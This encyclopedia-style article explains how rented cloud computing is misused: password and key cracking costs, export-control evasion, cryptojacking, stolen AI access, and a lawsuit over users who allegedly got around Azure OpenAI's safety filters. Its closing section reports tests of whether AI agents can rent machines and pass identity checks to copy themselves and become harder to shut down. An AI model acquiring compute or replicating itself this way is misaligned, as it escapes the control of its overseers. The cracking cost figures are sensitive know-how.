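# Misuse of rented cloud computing for large or prohibited calculations

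## What is rented computing power, and when is its use a misuse?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, fills large buildings with machines, lets customers run their own work on them and charges for the time. Nearly all of this work is ordinary, such as running websites, company databases and weather models or making film effects. But a person with a payment method can also rent far more computing power ("compute") than any machine in a home or small office has, for an afternoon or a month. Some customers have used it for work that a law or the provider forbids. They have searched for other people's passwords, mined cryptocurrency on other people's accounts, and trained artificial intelligence (AI) models on chips that the US government does not let them buy.

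### How renting works

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, gives the usual definition. The two features it lists that matter most here are that the customer gets machines automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff, and that the provider meters what the customer uses. It also separates three things a customer can rent: a finished application, such as web-based email; a platform on which the customer runs programs written with tools the provider supports; and infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw processing, storage and networks on which the customer can run any software, including the operating system. Misuse of computing power mostly involves IaaS, because there the customer decides what the machine calculates.

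The customer opens an account, enters a payment method, picks a type of machine and a region from a catalogue, and starts as many machines as the account allows. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls its machine rental service EC2. Under the standard terms in AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, the customer pays by the hour or second, with a 60-second minimum and no long-term commitment. A customer who commits to one or three years pays less. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* also lists "Spot" machines, which are idle capacity rented at a much lower price that AWS can take back at short notice.

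New accounts can rent only a little computing power. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that each account has a quota, or ceiling, on what it may run in each region, and that a request exceeding it fails. For the company's European Sovereign Cloud, AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists default quotas of five virtual processors for standard machines and zero for every family of machines with AI chips (processors, usually graphics processors or GPUs, built to do very many simple calculations at once). AWS raises quotas automatically as an account builds a history of use, and customers can also ask for more. Google Cloud is stricter with free-trial customers, who get $300 of credit but cannot add GPUs or request a higher quota.

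Anyone with a credit card can rent a handful of ordinary machines in minutes, but renting AI chips usually requires the provider's approval. Even then, the chips may not be available. In *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, a help page of the provider Crusoe, Desai explains that a higher quota does not guarantee that customers can start new machines at once, because the stock may have run out.

Crusoe is a "neocloud", a newer kind of provider that mainly rents out AI chips. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects neoclouds to take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030 (about $53 billion). Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* gives a figure more than seven times as high for just one year later, so the two firms are almost certainly counting different things. The number of companies renting out AI chips is growing, and a customer rejected by one can try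 others. Some customers are resellers, which rent the capacity on to others, so the provider may never learn who runs the job.

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS controls the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer controls everything that runs on top of that, including the operating system, the programs, the data and any encryption of the data. A provider therefore knows how many machines an account is running and for how long, but has to infer what they are doing.

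Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, pointed out that a cloud provider supplies computing power moment to moment and can shut it off at any time, whereas nobody can control what a chip does once it has been shipped abroad. They saw this as a reason to regulate rental less strictly than sales. But after the provider closes an account, the customer still has any password already found or trained model already downloaded.

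### Why some calculations need many machines

A calculation can be impractical on an ordinary computer because it would take too long, needs more memory than the computer has, or has parts that must exchange data faster than ordinary connections allow.

Computation for AI and scientific work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a large language model in 2023 took roughly 10^24 FLOP. A good desktop computer with a graphics card might manage 10^13 FLOP per second, so it would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. An AI chip in a data centre might sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40 times as fast. One such chip would still need about 80 years, but a thousand working together could finish in about a month.

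| Machines | FLOP per second | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary computer | 10^13 | about 3,200 years |
| One AI chip | 4 × 10^14 | about 79 years |
| 100 AI chips | 4 × 10^16 | about 9.5 months |
| 1,000 AI chips | 4 × 10^17 | about 29 days |
| 10,000 AI chips | 4 × 10^18 | about 3 days |

Every row with AI chips comes to the same total, about 694,000 chip-hours. Buying 10,000 chips costs ten times as much as buying 1,000, but renting 10,000 by the hour for three days costs, in principle, the same as renting 1,000 for a month. This is the main economic difference between renting and buying, for legitimate and illegitimate jobs alike. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, give it as the reason most AI developers rent, because the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since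 2010 and few developers could sensibly build their own data centres.

Memory is a separate limit. A model made up of 100 billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes 200 gigabytes just to store, and training needs several times that for intermediate results. A laptop typically has 16 or 32 gigabytes. The model has to be spread over many chips even if speed doesn't matter.

### Jobs that split and jobs that do not

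The table assumes that a thousand chips do a thousand times the work of one. Whether they really do depends on the job.

Searching for a secret key is the clearest example of a calculation that can be split among many machines. Suppose there are 2^50 possible keys, about 1.1 × 10^15, and one machine can test a billion per second. It would need 13 days to try them all. A thousand machines, each testing a different thousandth of the keys, would need 19 minutes, and they wouldn't have to communicate until one found the key. The size of such a job is measured in keys rather than FLOP, since testing a key involves little or no decimal arithmetic. Guessing passwords and mining cryptocurrency can be split up in the same way.

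Training a large AI model requires fast connections between chips because they must share their results repeatedly. Training runs in steps, often many thousands of them. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the examples and works out how the model's numbers should change. The chips then pool their results so that all of them begin the next step from the same updated model. For a model of 100 billion numbers, that means moving at least 200 gigabytes per step. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a household, each transfer takes about 27 minutes, and for 50,000 steps the transfers alone would take two and a half years. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, each transfer takes four seconds. One slow chip delays all the others, and a failed chip usually stops the run until engineers restart it from a saved copy.

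A cluster is a group of chips joined by fast links so that they can work on one job. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote that the most advanced models of the time were produced on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips, and that with the technology of that year the chips had to be physically together.

This difference affects who can rent what cheaply more than the size of the job does. A key search can run on old machines, or on machines spread across several countries or providers. It can also use Spot machines, because a machine that disappears halfway loses only its own part of the list. A large training run needs a large block of matching chips in one place for weeks. Heim and colleagues note that few providers can supply that much at once. Nobody can get it from a new account with a quota of zero, and a customer who wants it will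 normally have to negotiate a contract with people who know at least roughly what they are selling and to whom. Large training runs are therefore much harder to rent unnoticed than large searches. Smaller AI jobs, such as adapting an existing model on a single machine with eight chips, are closer to the key search in this respect.

### Three kinds of misuse

The arithmetic in a calculation reveals very little about whether it is a misuse. A company that tests whether its employees chose weak passwords runs the same search as a thief with a stolen password file. A language model trained for a military laboratory goes through the same steps as one trained for a translation service. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably tell a large training run from other work and measure its size, but could not learn finer details, such as what data went into it, without access to the customer's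 code and data. Whether a job is a misuse usually depends on facts outside the machine, and there are three such facts to distinguish.

Some customers give their true names and pay their bills but misuse rented computing power by running a job that the law or the provider forbids. Cracking stolen passwords to enter other people's accounts is a crime in most countries, whoever owns the computer. Mining cryptocurrency is lawful in most places, but Google Cloud bans it in its free trial terms, so a trial user who mines breaks a contract but probably no law. A mathematician who rents machines to factor a very large number, to test the strength of a type of encryption, breaks neither, though such work can look alarming. Identity checks do little to prevent this kind of misuse because the customers may have identified themselves truthfully.

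Renting computing power can be objectionable because the customer is a **barred user**, even if the purpose is ordinary, such as training a chatbot. The main case is a company headquartered in China that rents AI chips which US export controls prevent it from importing. For years, this did not in itself break any export rule. Heim and Egan told the US government in December 2023 that the controls then in force did not prohibit it, because they covered shipping chips but not using them remotely.

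The rules changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The bureau (BIS) is the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Its rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means above a threshold that BIS sets in total processing performance, a measure of the chips' peak speed. Whoever exports, re-exports or hands over the chips must get the licence, not the customer who logs in. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

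BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, so purpose still matters to some extent even here. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable", so it is disputed whether a rental from 2025, for example, broke US law. The safest description of most earlier rentals is that they went against the aim of the export controls without clearly breaking their text.

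Someone can steal computing power by taking over another customer's account, or by opening one with false payment details and never paying. This is a crime almost everywhere, as unauthorised access to a computer, fraud, or both, whatever the machines are used for. Signing up under false pretences also breaks the provider's terms, but an intruder in someone else's account has no agreement with the provider to break. The usage charges go first to the account's owner, and the provider bears the loss if the owner successfully disputes them or never existed. An identity check at sign-up does not prevent the hijacking of an existing account, because the real owner has already passed it.

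A case can fall under more than one of these headings. Mining on a hijacked account is theft, and it is also a forbidden purpose if the provider's terms ban mining. A barred company that rents through a front company under a false name may commit fraud in addition to any violation of export rules.

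## Which codes and passwords can rented machines break?

Encryption scrambles data using a secret number, the key. Someone without the key can try every possible key until the data becomes readable, which cryptographers call exhaustive key search. A key of 56 bits (binary digits) has 2^56 possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

Because the search is so easy to split among rented machines, its total cost does not depend on how many run at once. That cost equals the number of keys divided by the number one machine tests per hour, multiplied by the hourly price of a machine.

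### What a full search costs

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the dominant cipher from 1977 to the late 1990s, has a 56-bit key and has been insecure for decades. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a $250,000 machine that could try every key in under 56 hours. Curi Martínez and Ramele (2026), in *Renting the Cracking Machine with a Cost-and-Time Analysis*, asked what the same search would cost someone with only an AWS account. They rented 37 ordinary machines, each with eight virtual processors and costing $0.34 an hour, and split the keys equally among them. Their program had only the encrypted text of a Spanish poem, and identified the right key by checking whether the output looked like Spanish.

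They ran 15 trials, each time planting the key at a chosen distance from the start of one machine's share. In the first ten, the key lay within the first 100 million keys. These trials took just under two minutes and cost $0.41 on average, with most of the time spent starting the machines. In the other five, the key lay between 1 billion and 15 billion keys in, and the time grew in proportion to the distance. The longest took about 87 minutes and cost $18.14. From these five trials, they calculated a speed of 2.91 million keys per second per machine.

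No trial came close to a full search. Even in the longest, all 37 machines together had covered only about 0.0008% of the possible keys. The cost of the whole job is therefore a projection, which goes as follows:

- 2^56 is about 7.2 × 10^16 keys. The 37 machines together test about 108 million per second, so they would need 6.7 × 10^8 seconds, or 21 years.
- One machine tests about 10.5 billion keys per hour, so the job takes 6.9 million machine-hours. At $0.34 each, that is $2.3 million.
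- On average the key turns up halfway through, after 10.6 years and $1.2 million.

Finishing the average search in a day would take about 143,000 machines, for the same $1.2 million. Account quotas are also an obstacle, although Curi Martínez and Ramele conclude that budget is the only one. The machines would have over 1.1 million virtual processors in total, and a new account may start with a quota of five.

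*Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths* (Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues, 2012) estimated that finding a DES key on Amazon's machines would cost $5,865 for a customer who committed to three years and $14,790 for one who wanted the answer as soon as possible.

Those estimates are also 80 to 200 times lower than the 2026 one, even though the machines were much older. The main reason is faster software. The 2012 program worked on 128 keys at once, and its results imply about 22 million keys per second on the equivalent of a single 2007 processor. The 2026 program reached 2.91 million keys per second on eight virtual processors.

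GPUs cut the cost much further. Curi Martínez and Ramele expect a saving of "one to two orders of magnitude", which looks too low even on their own evidence. They cite a speed of 3.87 billion keys per second on one gaming card, from Tezcan's *Key lengths revisited* (2022), which is about 1,300 times the speed of one of their machines. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025) lists 16.5 billion keys per second for a newer gaming card, the RTX 4090. *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (Romailler, 2025) found machines with eight RTX 4090s for $3 to $5.50 an hour. One such machine could try every DES key in 6.3 days for about $460 to $840. It would on average need half that, so a realistic price for a DES key is a few hundred dollars rather than a million.

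### Where longer keys stop the search

Tezcan and Leander also give speeds for other ciphers on the same card. At Romailler's rental prices, trying every key would cost:

| Key length | Example | Time on one RTX 4090 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | DES | 51 days | $460–840 |
| 64 bits | older mobile phone networks (GSM) | 10 years | $34,000–62,000 |
| 80 bits | police and emergency radio (TETRA) | 1.4 million years | $4.5–8.2 billion |
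| 96 bits | some radio tags (RFID) | 22 billion years | $73–134 trillion |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 4 × 10^20 years | over $10^24 |

A criminal group could afford the 64-bit search. Almost no one but a government could afford the 80-bit search, and a government would probably build its own machines. No one could search every key of AES-128, the version with the shortest key of the cipher that replaced DES. The search would take a billion cards 400 billion years, about 30 times the age of the universe, and would cost about ten billion times the world's annual economic output. If rental became a million times cheaper, it would still cost thousands of years of world output. The US standards institute NIST recommends keys of at least 112 bits, and 128 bits for use after 2030.

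### RSA keys

RSA, a widely used method for encrypting data and signing messages, needs much longer keys because attackers have a far faster way to attack it than trying every possibility. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number, that is, find the two primes, can calculate the private key. The fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve.

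In 2015, Valenta, Cohney and colleagues adapted existing factoring software to run on machines rented from Amazon. *Factoring as a Service* reports that they factored a 512-bit RSA key in under four hours for $75. The first factoring of a key that size, in 1999, took an academic team seven months.

Most of the work, about 2,900 of some 3,200 processor-hours, can be divided among machines as easily as a key search. The rest involves one very large matrix, and the machines working on it have to keep exchanging data, so the network slows them down. As a result, adding machines made the job faster but more expensive, and large clusters tended to fail. Valenta and colleagues also could not get as many discounted Spot machines as they wanted, and saw prices jump when they launched a cluster of 50.

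The price had not fallen since 2012, when the mathematician Zachary Harris said he could factor 512-bit keys in "about 72 hours using Amazon Web Services for $75" (quoted in *How to make a security geek feel very old*, 2012). Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012) reported that he had broken the key Google used to sign its email and sent a message with a valid google.com signature. Mail servers use DKIM signatures to check that a message really comes from the domain it names.

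RSA keys of 512 bits were still common when Valenta and colleagues surveyed the internet. In September 2015, 2.6 million web servers (7.7%) and 1.5 million mail servers (30.8%) still accepted a weak 512-bit mode left over from old US export rules on encryption. Of 11,637 DKIM email-signing keys, 103 had 512 bits, and one had only 128 and took 132 milliseconds to factor. SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, describes a later survey by Andreas Wulf in *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*. Wulf found 1,726 RSA keys shorter than 1,024 bits among 476,617 DKIM records, and broke a 512-bit one on a cheap cloud server in under four days.

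The safety of 1,024-bit keys is harder to judge. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* reports that most DKIM keys have that length. In 2012, Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that factoring one on Amazon's machines would cost very roughly $380 million over three years, or $1.5 billion to finish sooner. The cost is almost certainly much lower now. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, using software that Anthropic's Claude had helped him adapt for GPUs. The work took about 30 GPU-years, which means about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

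The standard estimate for the number field sieve's running time on a number N gives a rough idea of what longer keys would take:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. Scaling up from Weis's result gives 900 GPU-years, or about $16 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A government or a large company could afford that. The estimate is crude because it ignores the extra memory and faster links that a bigger matrix needs, which would raise the cost, and newer methods, which would lower it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, have since found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and another to forge signatures made with them.

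The formula implies that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum, would take 35 billion times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key, or about a trillion GPU-years. A million GPUs would need a million years. At the same $2 an hour, this would cost about $18 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's annual output. Kleinjung and colleagues estimated about $100 quadrillion for each of the two main stages.

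A mathematical breakthrough could change this, though none has so far. On 30 November 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The claims were false. Martin (2026) explained in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the Anthropic papers behind the rumours concerned a different family of encryption and posed no immediate threat to that either.

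### Forging signatures with SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures normally cover the fingerprint rather than the file, so if two files have the same fingerprint (a "collision"), a signature on one is also valid for the other. SHA-1 was the standard hash function for nearly two decades. A plain SHA-1 collision gives the forger little control over what the two files contain, but a "chosen-prefix" collision lets the forger decide how each file begins, which is much more useful for fraud.

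In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost $2.77 million in rented computing power, and that the cost would fall to $43,000 by 2021. Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first one in 2017, using about 110 GPU-years of computation. In 2019 a chosen-prefix collision was expected to cost $100,000, according to a ZDNet report quoted in Slashdot's *Academics Improve SHA-1 Collision Attack, Make It Actually Dangerous*.

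In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision for $75,000 by renting 900 gaming graphics cards for two months. They calculated that it should cost $45,000 (107 card-years at $35 per card per month) without their false starts and the higher prices they had paid. A plain collision should cost $11,000, about a quarter of Schneier's figure for 2021. Better mathematics accounts for much of the fall in cost. Leurent and Peyrin's improvements alone cut the work by a factor of 11 for a plain collision and 13 for a chosen-prefix collision.

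Leurent and Peyrin forecast that a chosen-prefix collision would cost under $10,000 by 2025, which was too optimistic for anyone who rents. Romailler checked the forecast in January 2025 and found that 22 rented machines could produce a plain collision in under five days for less than $12,000. The same speeds and prices imply $25,000 to $46,000 for a chosen-prefix collision. An RTX 4090 does this work about 13 times as fast as the cards that Leurent and Peyrin used, but it costs 8 to 14 times as much to rent. Romailler's estimate fell below $10,000 only when he assumed buying two newer cards and running them at home. That estimate gives a running time of 413 days but includes enough electricity for almost three years.

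### Passwords

A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the hashes can guess passwords on any computer, hash each guess and look for a match. The website's limit on failed logins doesn't prevent this, because the thief doesn't enter the guesses on the website.

The cost depends mostly on which hash function the website chose. TechSpot reported tests in which one RTX 4090 made 300 billion guesses per second against NTLM, a fast hash that Microsoft Windows uses, and 200,000 per second against bcrypt, which is slow by design. For a random password made of the 95 characters on a standard keyboard, trying every possibility on one card at Romailler's prices would take:

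| Password length | NTLM | bcrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 6 hours, $2–4 | 1,050 years, $3.5–6.3 million |
| 10 characters | 6 years, $21,000–38,000 | 9.5 million years, $31–57 billion |
| 12 characters | 57,000 years, $190–340 million | 86 billion years, $280–520 trillion |

Websites can make bcrypt slower by raising its work setting, and each step up doubles the time each guess takes. The usual benchmark uses a very low setting. With Argon2, a newer method that also uses a lot of memory, the same graphics card can make only about 1,700 guesses per second at one common setting.

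Real passwords are usually weaker than the table suggests, because people choose names, words and simple patterns, and attackers try those first. Attackers can crack a short password even if it is stored with a slow hash. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 can crack an 8-digit passcode in just 3 hours* describes tests by the security company Hive Systems. Eight digits allow 100 million combinations, so three hours means about 9,300 guesses per second, which suggests a slow hash. The same card would try them all in under a millisecond if the passcode were hashed with NTLM.

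Gaming cards also crack passwords faster than the chips that AI companies use. In a benchmark summarised in daily.dev's *Is a $30,000 GPU Good at Password Cracking?*, the RTX 5090 was nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that costs about $30,000. Quotas and export controls on AI chips therefore do little to stop password cracking.

System administrators, security professionals and criminals all use the cracking program Hashcat, according to TechSpot. But the well-documented cases of code-breaking on rented machines, such as those of Harris, Wulf, and Leurent and Peyrin, involve researchers who published what they had done. Criminal cases are harder to document because the guessing happens on a copied file, and the victim sees only a login with the correct password. The prices above do not apply to criminals who use stolen cloud accounts.

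### Longer keys or stricter clouds?

Much of this work is legitimate. Companies test their employees' passwords, and some people try to recover forgotten passwords to their own files or cryptocurrency wallets. Amazon helped pay for the research by Valenta and colleagues. After Leurent and Peyrin reported their results, the developers of GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, made its current version reject SHA-1 signatures. A provider that blocked all such jobs would block this work too.

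It would not stop many attackers either. An RTX 4090, with a list price of $1,599, could find a DES key at home in 25 days on average. Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that, for long calculations, owning the machines costs at most half as much as renting them.

Longer keys give much better protection. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about 5 × 10^21 and adds almost none for the defender. Slow hashing does the same for passwords on a smaller scale. An extra tenth of a second per login barely affects a website, but an attacker must spend that time on every guess.

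Some systems are hard to upgrade, such as radios and phone networks with short keys built in, and no one can lengthen the key on a message that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Stricter cloud providers might delay attackers a little in those cases. Often, though, the owners could switch to longer keys but have not. The DKIM standard has required RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits since 2018, yet Wulf still found 1,726 that were shorter.

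## How is cloud computing obtained by theft or fraud?

A thief who runs a job on someone else's cloud account pays almost nothing for it, however much it would cost a customer. Thieves have mainly used stolen computing to mine cryptocurrency, and more recently some have started to resell access to AI models. Most of the known cases don't involve breaking codes or cracking passwords.

### Hijacked accounts, false names and free trials

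To take over a customer's account, a thief needs proof of identity that the provider accepts, such as a password or an API key. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request instead of logging in. Customers sometimes publish these keys by accident, for instance in code they share online. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected customers' login details from public sources.

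A hijacked business account is usually more useful to a thief than a new one, because its quotas have grown over the years and allow many machines to be started at once. Some intruders instead find a rented machine that its owner has left open to the internet and run their own programs on it without getting into the account, while the owner keeps paying for the machine.

Other thieves open accounts under invented names and never pay. This works because providers usually bill after the customer has used the machines. The main obstacle is the low quota on a new account, so the fraudster has to open many accounts or persuade the provider to raise the limits.

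Criminals also sell false accounts in bulk. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based business that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft lists phishing, spam and extortion among the accounts' uses, but not heavy computing. Still, the number of accounts suggests that sign-up checks had become easy to get past. Microsoft reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the group's infrastructure.

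Free trials are a smaller target. Providers offer credit to attract new customers, and a person can keep collecting it by signing up repeatedly under different names. Only the provider loses money. When limits are as tight as Google Cloud's, each account yields so little that the abuse is only worthwhile for someone who can open thousands of accounts.

### Why thieves mine cryptocurrency

Computers around the world, rather than a central bank, keep the accounts of Bitcoin, Monero and many other cryptocurrencies. They compete to add the next batch of payments to a shared record by guessing numbers until a hash function turns one into a result below a set limit. The network pays the winner in new coins. Most miners, the people who run these computers, join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the winnings in proportion to each member's work.

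Cryptocurrency mining turns almost any stretch of computing time into a small, fairly predictable payment. The miner needs no customers, data or fast links between machines, and keeps the coins already earned if the provider shuts a machine down. By contrast, a cracked password or a trained AI model is worth nothing to a thief who can't use or sell it.

Renting cloud computing to mine cryptocurrency is rarely worth the money. When mining is profitable, more people join in and each machine's share shrinks, so soon only those with cheap electricity and efficient equipment make money. Renting costs much more than electricity. Trend Micro's *Organizations should take cloud cryptomining attacks seriously* also describes these thin margins, and notes that illicit miners avoid the problem by making the victim pay all the costs.

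Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, estimated how much more the victims lose than the thief gains. Lang works for the security company Sysdig, which had studied TeamTNT, a group (or possibly one person) that broke into cloud machines to mine Monero. The estimate goes as follows:

- Sysdig's researchers found ten of TeamTNT's Monero wallets and traced about 40 coins paid into them, worth about $8,100 in April 2022.
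- They tested many types of AWS machine and found that mining one coin typically cost about $11,000 in rent.
- At that price the traced coins would have cost about $430,000 to mine, or $53 for every dollar that TeamTNT received.

The $430,000 is a calculation, not a total of real bills. It suits cases where a thief starts new machines on the victim's account. But TeamTNT mainly broke into machines that were already running, and their owners would have paid much of that rent anyway. Those owners lost speed instead. According to Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining*, the extra load can make a website unreliable and drive customers away. The ratio of victims' losses to thieves' earnings also depends on the price of Monero. If the coin had been worth twice as much, the victims would have lost about $26 for each dollar the thieves earned.

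Even so, the gap between the cost of the computing and the value of the coins is wide enough to explain why the miners steal. A paying customer would have spent $11,000 to mine a Monero coin worth about $200. At the same rate, a $300 free trial would produce less than $6 of Monero. Lang reports that TeamTNT allegedly compromised more than 10,000 systems in one campaign. The coins traced to it come to less than a dollar per system, although it probably had other wallets that Sysdig did not find.

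### The Parks case

Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers between January and August 2021, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero.

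Parks registered many accounts of his own rather than breaking into other people's. He used different names, email addresses and companies, including one called MultiMillionaire LLC. He then talked the providers into giving him more computing power. He told one of them that he was building an online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously," but neither the company nor the students existed. In *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), prosecutors also alleged that he had persuaded the providers to let him pay later. When they asked about his unusual usage and growing debts, he put them off.

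In December 2024, Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carried up to 20 years in prison. In August 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz he bought with the proceeds, and left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

The providers lost at least $3.50 for every dollar that Parks mined, far less than Lang's figure of $53. The choice of coin probably explains part of the difference. Lang notes that mining on GPUs was more lucrative than mining Monero on ordinary processors, and Ether was the main coin mined on GPUs in 2021. Ether's network stopped using mining in September 2022, so that option no longer exists. The ratios also rest on different evidence, since Lang estimated victims' costs from test machines, while prosecutors valued the services Parks actually took.

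At $2 per GPU-hour, $3.5 million would rent 1.75 million hours on AI chips, more than twice what a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs. However, Parks had spread his computing over many accounts and two providers, which suits mining but would have been close to useless for training a large model.

The case also shows the risk of relying on customers' own explanations. The providers asked Parks what he was doing, and he had an answer ready. Checking whether the training company existed, as some know-your-customer proposals would require, might have exposed him much sooner.

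### Stolen access to AI models

Since 2024, thieves have also used stolen keys to run advanced AI models at the customer's expense or to sell access to them. Large cloud companies let customers send questions to these models and charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Security companies call the theft "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). Sysdig, which calls it "the new cryptomining", documented early cases in mid-2024.

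The most detailed recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Mandiant dealt with several cases in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves.

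*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) gives more detail about one seller, which offered unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month when a legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers linked the service to someone who had made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. If those requests account for the whole sum, each cost about $2 and the charges averaged roughly $2,000 a minute.

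These prices help explain why thieves might switch from mining. Lang estimated that a dollar's worth of stolen computing produced about two cents of Monero, while the $60 service charged between 24% and 60% of the legitimate price. The comparison is rough, because "unlimited" use may cost the victim far more than any normal plan. The service would need almost 17,000 subscribers to take in $1 million in a month, so its income may well have been a small fraction of what its victims lost.

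Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour stolen AI access over mining. Google sells security services, and it has not published a count showing that this switch has happened. However, there is other evidence of growing interest. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security detected with honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Because the targets were decoys, these were attempts rather than successful thefts.

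Google found that some groups now specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access from many victims and resell it. A buyer may never deal with the person who stole the key. Some intruders also start machines with AI chips on the victim's account, though Tredger's dollar figures are for the use of models.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over resold access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that they used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. They allegedly got around its safety filters and produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Some defendants allegedly supplied the tools and stolen access, and others used them.

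The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates its report of the seizure order to 10 January 2025, about three weeks after the case began. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

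The lawsuit showed that a provider can use existing law to shut down part of such a business quickly, even before it knows who runs it. Microsoft relied on laws against computer intrusion, copyright and trademark violations, and racketeering, none of which were written for AI. It also sued three users who did not appear to have made prohibited images, because it considered entering the service with stolen keys unlawful in itself.

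The early orders did not decide whether the allegations were true. Seizing a website in the United States also does not bring a defendant in Iran to court. Microsoft believes it cut off the group's income, but Google's figures from 2026 show that the wider trade continued.

### AI agents that acquire computing power

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by running commands on a computer. Researchers have begun to test whether an agent could get computing power for itself, because an agent that could rent its own machines would be much harder to shut down.

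RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In the first results, from April 2025, models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of the necessary skills were improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings. Models were getting better at passing identity checks, among other tasks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Success in a simplified test does not show that a model could get past a real provider's fraud department. But these results are more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since.

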